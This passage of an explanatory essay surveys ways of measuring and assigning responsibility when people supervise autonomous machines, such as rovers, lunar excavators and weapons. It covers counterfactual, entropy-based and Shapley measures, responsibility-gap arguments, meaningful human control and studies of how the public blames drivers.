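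The averages also assume that the rovers get into trouble independently. If ten rovers are working in the same area at sunset, they may all need the driver within a few minutes, and the last would wait almost half an hour. One driver can safely supervise ten rovers only if each can stay in a safe state until the driver gets to it.

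## How much of an outcome did the human cause?

Suppose a driver approves a route, the software steers, and the rover slides down a slope. The approval, the steering and the loose soil all helped to cause the slide. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate how much of it was due to the driver. Some apply to a single event, and others average over many decisions. A control-room operator who ruins a tank of milk can have full causal responsibility by one method and none by another.

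### How close was the action to being decisive?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as:

1/(N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's own action became decisive. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. In an election won 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before a voter's own vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Anyone whose action was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

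Suppose a rover needs approval to cross a slope, everyone asked approves, and the rover slides. The degree depends on the approval rule.

| Rule | Other changes needed (N) | Degree for each approver |
|---|---|---|
| One operator decides | 0 | 1 |
| Three approvers, any one is enough | 2 | 1/3 |
| Three approvers, two must agree | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three approvers, all must agree | 0 | 1 |

If any one of three approvers can authorize the action, one person's refusal would have made no difference unless the other two had also refused. If all three must agree, any one of them could have prevented the slide, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

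The same number can help engineers find weak points. If a rover's safe stop depends on one slip sensor, that sensor has a degree of 1, and the rover could be lost if it fails. If three sensors detect the slip and any one can trigger the stop, each has a degree of 1/3, and the rover still stops if two fail.

The calculation assumes that everyone knows exactly what happened and how each part affected the others. Even then, the answer can depend on which alternatives count as possible. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if Billy could have thrown and missed, and 1/2 if we assume he never misses.

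This measure seems to match how people think about groups. The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged members of a team that had to count triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted those judgements better than either a simple test of whether each member's action was decisive or a model based on how far off each member's count was.

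### Adding what the person knew

Chockler and Halpern define a second quantity, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew before acting. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

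Suppose that approving a rover's route will cause a slide if the soil is loose and do no harm if it is firm. A driver who thinks there is a 5% chance of loose soil has a degree of blame of 0.05 for approving the route. If a manager had passed on test results that raised this estimate to 60%, the driver's degree of blame for the same approval would be 0.6.

The degree of blame depends on which estimate we use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if we go by what the doctor knew, but high if we go by what the doctor should have known. The formula works with either estimate, and someone still has to decide what the doctor should have known.

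### Averaging over many decisions

Douer and Meyer argue that the counterfactual measure is of limited use for designing systems because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, and neither is available before a mission. A designer wants to know how much a driver will typically contribute over thousands of decisions, some of which will depend on chance. Their Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model is meant to estimate this using entropy.

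Entropy measures how hard something is to predict. If a rover goes or stops with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the entropy of its action is:

H = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂

Entropy is measured in bits. A rover that goes half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. One that goes 90% of the time is easier to predict, so its entropy is lower, at 0.47 bits. One that always goes has an entropy of 0.

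Now let Z be the action the rover carries out and Y the software's recommendation. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the action, on average, once we know the recommendation. ResQu defines the human's share as:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The human's share ranges from 0, when we can always predict the rover's action from the recommendation, to 1, when knowing the recommendation doesn't reduce our uncertainty about the action at all.

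Suppose the software recommends "go" and "stop" equally often. The driver has the final word and agrees 80% of the time, whichever the recommendation is. The rover still goes half the time overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the rover follows it with probability 0.8 and does the opposite with probability 0.2:

H(Z|Y) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72

The driver's share is therefore about 0.72.

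| How often the driver agrees | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

A driver who overrules one recommendation in five gets a share of 72% because the share is the fraction of the unpredictability in the rover's actions that the software's recommendation doesn't account for. It is not the fraction of decisions the driver changed or of accidents the driver caused. Z is only the action, so the measure doesn't cover whether the rover slid afterwards.

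This simplified formula applies when a machine gives a recommendation and a human makes the final choice. The general formula replaces Y with everything the machine measured, calculated and chose.

### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer applied ResQu to a weapon system in which a machine classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a human decides whether to engage. The human and the machine receive different evidence. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well each can tell targets from non-targets. If each kind of object produces a bell-shaped spread of readings, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An observer with a d′ of 0 can only guess, while one with a d′ of 3 rarely makes mistakes.

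The human's share depends strongly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the human's. In the main example, one object in five was a target. The human's share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the human, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as sensitive. When the two were equally sensitive, the human's share was 40–60% if both were good and 60–80% if both were poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the human already knows.

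The human's share is larger when the human and the machine's designers have different preferences. Suppose the designers set a rover's software to avoid needless stops, but the driver cares more about avoiding slides. The software's recommendations then reflect a trade-off the driver would not have made, so the driver should rely on them less, even if the software is better at recognising loose soil. In the weapon example, with a machine three times as sensitive as the human, a large difference in preferences raised the human's share from under 10% to 40–50%.

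The model also attributes the same share of the outcome to the human whether they are in the loop or on the loop, because in both cases they see the same information and have the final say.

The model doesn't include time, so it can't account for vetoes that arrive too late. A designer could partly allow for delay by defining Z as what the rover actually did. If half the overrides from the driver who agrees 80% of the time arrived too late, the driver would change only 10% of the actions, and H(Z|Y)/H(Z) would fall from 0.72 to 0.47. If all the overrides arrived too late, the ratio would be 0.

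The weapon results also assume that the human is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and combines both sources of evidence in the best possible way. All versions of ResQu assume that neither the human nor the machine changes over time. A driver who is learning the job or getting tired breaks this assumption. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the human's share at different times to see whether it settles.

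### Do people behave as the model predicts?

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting items based on the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. An automatic aid also showed a red or green signal for each item. The students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

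In the first experiment, the researchers made the task hard for 30 students and easier for another 30 by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Each student judged 100 items with a weak aid, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. The first 50 with each aid were mainly for practice.

In the second experiment, another 30 students did the hard version with two strong aids. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set to avoid missing defects, so it flagged nearly all the defective items but also 65% of the good ones.

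| Student's task | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, with different priorities | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the six predicted and measured averages was 0.98, so the model put the conditions in nearly the right order. But its predictions were spread too widely, ranging from 12% to 87% while the measured shares ranged from 43% to 85%. The largest errors came when people had a hard task and a strong aid, as a driver would with software that drives much better than they do.

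Those students overestimated their own ability and ignored the aid too often. Their combined sensitivity with the strong aid was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so their extra share of the decisions made the results worse than if they had always followed it.

Students rated their own contribution higher when their measured share was higher, but the ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on that share. Most of the students were studying engineering. The experiments used a simple task with immediate feedback, whereas a rover's driver might never find out whether a cautious stop was necessary.

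### The coin-flip objection

ResQu measures how much the supervisor influences the outcome, regardless of whether they use good judgement. A supervisor who ignores the software and flips a coin would have a human share of 1, because knowing the software's recommendation would not help us predict what the rover will do.

Suppose "go" is the right answer half the time, and the software is right 98% of the time in both cases. Here is how four supervisors would compare:

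| Supervisor | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 | 98% |
| Overrules the software only when it is wrong | 0.14 | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 2% |

The perfect supervisor's share is about one-seventh of the coin-flipper's. The supervisor who always does the opposite of what the software recommends changes every decision but has a share of 0, because we can predict exactly what the rover will do from the recommendation.

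These results follow from how the model treats randomness. It assumes that the system adds no noise, so it attributes to the human all the uncertainty that the machine's variables leave unexplained. Careless slips and wise corrections both count as human contributions. On a real rover, a command garbled by the radio link would also count as one.

The objection is weaker when the model predicts how a rational person would behave, because a rational person overrules the machine only when doing so is likely to help. It matters more when researchers calculate the share from what people actually do, as the students with the hard task and the strong aid showed.

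The share also depends on how much the software's recommendations vary. In the earlier veto example, a supervisor blocked 158 of 10,000 decisions. If the software had proposed driving every time, its proposals would have carried no information about which ones the supervisor would block. The supervisor's share would then have been 1, even though more than 98% of the proposals would have gone ahead.

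Entropy also does not reflect the stakes. Suppose a system recommends "go" and "stop" equally often, and a supervisor overrules it once in 10,000 decisions. The human share would be about 0.0015, even if that one override saved the rover. Douer and Meyer argue that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, so they propose using ResQu to measure how meaningful human involvement is. But a low share could mean either that the supervisor has no real power or has rarely needed to use it.

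### Judging one decision after the fact

In the dairy that Douer and colleagues studied, the operator's average contribution could differ greatly from the effect of a single button press. The operator's best policy was always to obey the alert and flush the container, so the ResQu share, which measures how much the operator adds to the automatic system on average, is 0. But if the alert is false, the milk would have survived had the operator not pressed the button, so Chockler and Halpern's counterfactual measure gives that press a degree of 1.

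The researchers asked five people at the dairy about such a case. The operator thought the person who pressed the button had little responsibility, but the other four thought that person had full or nearly full responsibility. In another scenario, an operator doubted an alert, went to check and found it was correct. Three of the five held that operator responsible for the cost of the delay. The researchers call these answers anecdotal because there were only five respondents.

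Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, later developed two measures for single events. Entropy can't be calculated from one event because it depends on how often each action occurs. The first measure is how much the person's own information contributed to the decision, and the second is how reasonable the decision was.

The worked example is about a generic warning system, but the same numbers could describe a rover. Suppose one slope in five has loose soil. The software warns that the slope ahead is loose, and based on the warning alone, the probability of loose soil is 72%. The driver has independent evidence that the soil is firm, and based on that evidence alone, the probability of loose soil is 1%. Combining the two in the best way gives a probability of 8%.

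The information measure compares the combined estimate with the estimate from each source:

human information share = D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, human)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. The combined estimate of 8% is much closer to the driver's 1% than to the software's 72%, so the driver's share is high, at 79%.

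The reasonableness measure compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the soil is loose. A correct decision is worth 10, a needless stop loses 10 and driving onto loose soil loses 20. The expected value of driving is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6, and that of stopping is 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4. If the driver drives and the rover slides, the decision still scores 1, the highest possible, because driving was the best choice given the evidence.

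Unlike ResQu, this separates influence from judgement. It also lets investigators recognise bad luck, since a driver in this position would expect to be wrong 8% of the time.

The reasonableness score, exp(value of chosen action − value of best action), depends on the units used to measure value. If the best action is worth 7 and the chosen one 6, the score is 0.37. In units ten times as large, the same values become 0.7 and 0.6, and the score rises to 0.90. Douer and Meyer find that scores in their examples are almost always close to 0 or 1, but this is partly a result of the scale they chose. Investigators would have to agree on a scale before using intermediate scores.

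Both measures also rely on reconstructing what the driver knew. Investigators can usually see what the driver did, but not the probabilities the driver had in mind, so they have to calculate what an ideal decision-maker would have believed.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Mu and Najib (2026) combine counterfactual reasoning with probability in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in the snow and will crash only if neither stops. Neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, vehicle A would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and vehicle B a 60% chance.

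The method finds the lowest possible chance of a crash when some vehicles behave as they actually did and the others do everything they can to prevent it.

| Vehicles that still don't brake | Lowest chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only A | 0.6 |
| Only B | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

They then divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. If A joins first, its failure to brake raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If A joins after B, the chance rises from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. A's responsibility is the average of the two increases, 0.64, and the same calculation gives 0.24 for B. A has more responsibility because its braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash.

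The two shares add up to 0.88, not 1, because there would still have been a 12% chance of a crash if both vehicles had braked. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents with equal effects get equal shares, and that an agent with no effect gets none.

This method can account for signal delay. Suppose the rover will certainly slide unless the driver or the rover's software stops it. Because of the delay, the driver's stop command would work only 10% of the time, while the software's would work 90%. If neither tries to stop the rover, the driver's share is 0.055 and the software's is 0.855. If the driver moved close enough for stop commands to work 90% of the time, each share would be 0.495.

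The method treats group decisions differently from Chockler and Halpern's measure. If three approvers all allow a crossing that is certain to cause a slide, and blocking the crossing would certainly have prevented it, each approver gets a Shapley share of 1/3, whether one approval was enough or all three were necessary. Shapley shares divide a fixed total, so they can't show that each approver could have prevented the slide alone when all three approvals were necessary.

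To use the method, investigators need to know each agent's strategy and the probability of every result. The strategies must also depend only on the current state, so the method treats a driver who has ignored five warnings the same as one who has ignored none, unless the state includes a record of the warnings. The number of groups to compare doubles with each extra agent, from 4 for two agents to 1,024 for ten.

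### Why a causal share is not a share of the blame

In the earlier example of the rover that hit a seismometer, the software's wrong rating, the manager's clearance and the driver's approval were each necessary for the collision. All three therefore have a counterfactual degree of 1, although the manager knew about the danger and the driver did not.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the other actions the person could have taken, both of which they consider necessary for moral judgements. Mu and Najib also say they are not formalising moral responsibility.

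The reasonableness measure comes closer to a moral judgement, but it takes the person's information as given. It could show that the driver made the best choice with the evidence available, but not that the evidence was poor because the manager had withheld the test results, or that the manager had a duty to share them.

A low share is not an excuse either. One driver might study every route and approve them all because the software is always right. Another might approve them all without looking. Both would have a ResQu share of 0, but only the second would have neglected their duty.

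## Can a harm be nobody's fault?

When the rover wrecked the seismometer, a manager was to blame for clearing the software for loose soil without telling the driver that nobody had tested it there. Some accidents, however, are nobody's fault.

Suppose a company runs an excavator on the Moon from a control room on Earth. The software learns as it works, storing a picture of each patch of ground and a record of how easy it was to dig. Before launch, engineers tested the excavator around cables, and it avoided every one. On the Moon, it digs fastest when it starts at thin dark cracks, so it learns to start there. Five weeks later, a neighbouring company lays a dark power cable along the edge of the site, as the two companies had agreed, and dust settles on it. The excavator treats the cable as a crack and cuts it. The supervisor is watching closely, but the pictures reach Earth only after the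 bucket has closed.

A machine may cause harm even though the engineers tested its software carefully, the supervisor was alert, and nobody hid anything. A harm like this, for which no person seems fairly to blame, is called a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar one about weapons. Applied to the excavator, their combined reasoning looks like this:

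1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee enough of what it would do.
2. The engineers could not predict or control what the excavator would do once it had learned from the ground on the Moon.
3. The manager and the supervisor could not do so either.
4. The excavator itself cannot deserve blame.
5. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for the cable.

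The first premise fits the way people treat ordinary machines. Matthias points out that an operating manual describes what a machine will do, so people who use the machine as described accept responsibility for the results. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that. But no manual can list everything a machine will do after it has learned from its surroundings.

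Matthias supports the second premise by imagining a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the terrain with estimates of how hard it was to cross, then falls into a hole. Its programmers can reply that their method was sound and that the vehicle acted on information it had gathered on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error will also make some errors, so its designers have to permit them.

The third premise depends partly on speed and information. Matthias argues that people can't supervise a machine that acts too fast for them or has information they lack. The signal delay creates this problem for the excavator's supervisor. The manager's position is less clear, because the manager chose to run the excavator near other people's equipment.

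To support the fourth premise, Sparrow argues that blaming a machine makes sense only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering. If we punished a machine and later found it innocent, we would have to feel we had seriously wronged it. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this condition.

Sparrow then adds the premise that, in war, someone must be able to bear responsibility for every death. If nobody can, using the weapon is wrong. This reasoning would not forbid excavators that cut cables, since the premise concerns only deaths. Matthias does not call for a ban. He thinks society needs learning machines and must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

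Some accidents have always been nobody's fault. Matthias also describes an ordinary Mars vehicle that falls into a hole because a sandstorm and the signal delay prevent its operator from steering it properly. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. The worry about learning machines is that such cases will become common and will result from decisions that people used to make and answer for.

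### How much does someone have to foresee?

Nobody foresaw that the excavator would mistake this cable for a crack, but the manager could easily have foreseen that it would sometimes dig in the wrong place. Suppose the company knows that one dig in 10,000 damages someone else's equipment, and the excavator digs 100 times a day. After 300 days, the chance of at least one such accident is about 95%. Is knowing this enough to make the manager responsible for the accident?

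Matthias argues that statistics on how often a machine goes wrong are "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because they don't prevent any particular error. However, he accepts that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Similarly, if a company can be to blame for putting a learning excavator near cables, the responsibility gap covers only the particular dig, and someone may still be to blame for the damage.

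Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with long-range artillery. Officers who order artillery fire know that some shells may land off target, and they are responsible when that happens. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of 2007 but not for future ones that really choose their own targets, which would be more like child soldiers. A child might kill a particular person more reliably than a bomb would, but the commander doesn't control what the child decides, and the child is too young to bear responsibility. Sparrow therefore sees a difficulty beyond unpredictability, because something other than the commander makes the choice and we can't hold it responsible.

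An excavator that sorts ground into easy and hard seems much closer to the artillery shell than to the child, so the comparison supports holding the manager responsible for deciding to run it there. That doesn't mean the manager deserves blame. If the digging was important, the risk was small and the company took sensible precautions, the manager may have made a good decision that turned out badly. But if a simple keep-out zone around the cable would have prevented the accident, the manager probably deserves blame for not setting one.

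### Tracking and tracing

The gap argument is about whom to blame after an accident. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) addresses the earlier question of what has to be in place for people to control a machine in a way that makes them responsible for it. It adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help an injured person fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

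Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two conditions for machines, both of which are necessary for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for it.

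A system can behave well without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To test for tracking, we need to know what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. The excavator fails this test. It dug into a dark crack, which was fine, but it would have dug in the same way if the dark line had been a cable.

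Tracking can fail while tracing succeeds. Suppose the manager knows that the software sometimes mistakes dusty cables for cracks, but accepts responsibility for any damage and lets the excavator work beside the cable. The manager wants the cable to stay intact, but the excavator can't respond to that reason. If it cuts the cable, the manager is clearly responsible.

Tracing can also fail while tracking succeeds. Suppose the excavator reliably avoids cables in the conditions at the site. The engineers know it would miss one under thick dust, but they think safety on the Moon is the manager's job. The manager accepts that job but believes the software can detect a cable under any amount of dust. No one involved both understands this limit and feels responsible for safety. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and its commanders, and conclude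 that it creates a responsibility gap.

The remedies go beyond better software. If a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists, separate lanes can keep them apart. Similarly, a fence around the cable or a keep-out zone on the excavator's map could keep the excavator away from the cable. To improve tracing, the company could train the manager to recognise the software's limits, and it could specify who answers for damage.

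Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. They say the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same logic, an excavator sent to cut a rival's cable would be under meaningful human control.

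It can also be hard to establish whether a system tracks human reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the account to cars, treats tracking as a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that sometimes reasons don't make either option better, yet the options aren't equally good, as when someone chooses between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist. An excavator might have to choose between disturbing ground that scientists want to study and delaying a crew's water supply. If human reasons don't settle that choice, even a system that tracks them perfectly can't use them to decide.

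### Control through limits set in advance

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can meaningfully control a machine even if nobody can intervene once it starts. One example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. Soldiers who know this can keep it away from building sites, or use it near farms only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. They can also limit where it goes and how long it operates, and require several sensors to agree before it fires.

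Each limit rules out some ways the weapon could go wrong. Wood uses a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. People need to be in the policy loop, but not necessarily in the firing loop. The same approach would suit an excavator on the Moon, where signal delay often keeps people out of the second loop anyway.

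Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out what a competent user has decided. The user has to understand the machine well enough to foresee and limit its likely results, but doesn't have to predict every detail. Soldiers who throw a grenade control the weapon, even though they can't predict where each fragment will go.

A "will-offloading" system leads people to defer to it instead of deciding for themselves, which can happen even when a human makes every final decision. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager who rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an accredited system, without knowing that the system is biased. The manager can't give the real reason for the rejection and has become little more than a messenger. Sparrow has a similar worry about fighter pilots who rely on software to mark aircraft as friend or foe. Requiring the excavator's supervisor to approve every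 dig might therefore achieve little if the supervisor's only picture labels the cable as a crack.

Wood also objects to the tracking condition. Suppose you set an office thermostat and forget that a colleague with a medical condition, who needs a warm room, is coming to visit. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but Wood thinks you still control it and have used your control badly. One possible reply is that a "system" in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account includes the people and institutions around the technology, as Kozlovski emphasises, so a person who remembered to adjust the thermostat could supply the missing response. On that reading, a keep-out zone drawn by the manager could count as control under both accounts, but the accounts would still differ on the person who forgot the visit. Wood's view seems more useful there, because it treats negligence as a misuse of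 control, and negligent people shouldn't be able to escape blame by arguing that they had no control.

However, Wood's argument doesn't cover the excavator in the original story. Wood assumes that people have ultimate control over a machine's program, and notes in a footnote that this excludes machines that learn while in use. Wood suggests that weapons that learn in use probably shouldn't be deployed. That doesn't answer Matthias's central case, but it points to a way of avoiding it. The company could switch off learning before the excavator starts work, or have engineers test each update before it takes effect. Matthias would expect this to make the excavator less useful, because machines in changing surroundings need to keep learning. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how much learning on the Moon improves the excavator's work, which the company could measure.

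### Sharing the responsibility

Some philosophers think that existing ways of assigning responsibility can deal with these cases. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology has created a responsibility gap, and so rejects both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the supposed gap. Tigard thinks our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to include new kinds of machine.

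Some organisations already share responsibility among their members. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command does this, because decision-makers at each level limit what happens at the levels below. The people who create an autonomous weapon and their civilian and military superiors can then share responsibility for what it does. The excavator's company has a similar structure, in which engineers choose how the software learns and managers choose where it works.

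Sharing responsibility helps when several people were each slightly at fault. For example, the engineers might have tested too few kinds of cable, and the manager might have set too narrow a safety margin. But if nobody did anything wrong, there is no blame to share.

Responsibility can also be collective, belonging to a group as a whole. Suppose the engineers and the site team each reasonably assumed that the other was checking what the excavator had learned. No individual neglected a duty, but the company failed to give anyone the job. It seems natural to say that the company was at fault. However, a company can't suffer any more than an excavator can, so it doesn't meet Sparrow's condition for blame. People who think companies can deserve blame need a different account of what blame requires.

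Another option is to choose someone in advance to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about treating commanders unfairly, since the person would have agreed to it. But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. If a director accepts responsibility for the excavator and it cuts a cable through bad luck, the director may owe the neighbour an apology and repairs without having done anything wrong. The arrangement could also protect people who were careless, if everyone stopped looking for faults once the director had accepted responsibility.

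### Answering without being at fault

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harms caused by AI leave too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener uses "responsible" to mean morally answerable, which is different from blameworthy. People are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything that duty required.

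In the main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken every reasonable care hits and kills a child. The driver isn't at fault, but it would be callous to call the death bad luck and drive on. Kiener argues that the child's parents have a right to an answer from the driver. The answer might be short. For example, the driver might acknowledge that they tried to prevent the accident and failed for reasons beyond their control.

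Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If parents have good reason to take their children to the beach and can't do it today, the reason doesn't disappear. They should do the next best thing, perhaps go tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, a driver who failed to protect a child still has reason to acknowledge what happened and treat the family with respect.

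By this standard, several people at the excavator company could owe the neighbour an answer. The engineers designed the software, the testers approved it, and the manager chose where the excavator would dig. They all contributed to the accident and had a duty to guard against damage. The supervisor's case is less clear, because watching the excavator did not cause it to cut the cable. With so many people answerable, the neighbour may struggle to get a full explanation from any of them. Kiener accepts that this abundance is difficult to deal with in practice.

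Matthias and Kiener disagree, even though Kiener sets blame aside. Matthias counts being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs as one kind of responsibility, and thinks it requires control, as blame does. Kiener thinks a person can owe an answer for something they could not control. Other philosophers disagree with Kiener about the lorry driver. David Shoemaker, for instance, holds that the driver isn't answerable because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener offers the theory as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family, and says it is not a conclusive argument.

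### When a gap might be welcome

Most of these writers treat a responsibility gap as a problem, but Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome one. Moral choices are often tragic, meaning that every option involves a serious wrong or loss. For example, if two crews are stranded on the Moon and a rescue vehicle can reach only one, whoever chooses will have left the other crew to die, and may feel guilty for life even if the choice was right. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare people some of this moral and psychological burden.

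Delegation may not remove the choice entirely. Someone still has to decide to use the machine, and probably to tell it whether to favour the larger crew or the one with less oxygen. Setting a general rule months in advance may be easier to bear than choosing between two groups of people on the radio. But it could also become a way to avoid thinking about a decision that deserves thought.

Danaher does not claim that every gap is good. The argument does not excuse the excavator's company, because avoiding the cable would not have required anyone to sacrifice something of similar importance.

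### Where the disagreement lies

Changing the details of the excavator story helps separate the disagreements. First, suppose the engineers could have looked through the stored pictures, noticed that the software rated dark lines as easy to dig, and realised that a cable might look the same. They would have had much more control than the second premise allows. Matthias recognises that people can read and correct the rules in some programs, but have to infer from a neural network's behaviour what it has learned. This part of the dispute is about facts, and better tools for inspecting software could change the answer.

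Suppose that no inspection would have revealed the problem, but the company knew that one dig in 10,000 would damage something. People could agree on these facts and still disagree about blame. Someone who accepts the artillery comparison would hold the manager responsible for taking a known risk. Someone who agrees with Matthias would want the manager to have had control over this particular dig. A known risk seems to be enough for blame if taking it was unreasonable. The important question is then whether the company should have run the excavator there with those precautions, which is a familiar kind of question about dangerous machines.

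Finally, suppose everyone agrees that the risk was reasonable and nobody was at fault. Some people would still think something was missing if the company did nothing in response. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the debate to an older one about the place of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, in responsibility. If blame is mainly a way to express deserved resentment, the neighbour has nobody to resent, and the cut cable is just an accident. But if holding people responsible is also a way to get explanations and prevent further harm, the neighbour can still reasonably expect something from the company. Before the excavator starts work, the company could appoint someone who understands its software, has the power to change how it digs, and must explain to the neighbours any damage it causes.

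## How do people, investigators and courts divide blame?

After an accident, people blame someone whether or not philosophers agree that anyone deserves it. The public, safety investigators and courts all reach conclusions, but they use different evidence and answer different questions.

### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. The car has two drivers, each either a human or a machine. The first drives, and the second watches and should correct any mistake. In some stories, the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second does nothing, so both have made a mistake.

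In the first study, 786 people in the US rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, on scales from 0 to 100. When only the second driver made a mistake, that driver's ratings were about 64 points higher than the other's, and whether the driver was human made little difference. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, the human's ratings were about 17 points higher.

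The machine's rating also depended on its partner. The average rating was 68 when machines filled both roles. When a human was supposed to be watching instead, the driving machine's rating fell to 57, although it had driven the same way.

Four more studies found the same pattern, but its size varied a lot.

| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human when both made mistakes |
|---|---|---|
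| 1. Cars with two drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. The same, compared with cars with one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Stories that looked like newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same articles, with a nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers, and suggest that national safety rules may be necessary. The 2.6-point difference in the fifth study, which is probably the best guide to what the public thinks, is weak support for that worry. Participants also read short stories and judged them individually, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence and argue with one another.

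### How much the machine decided

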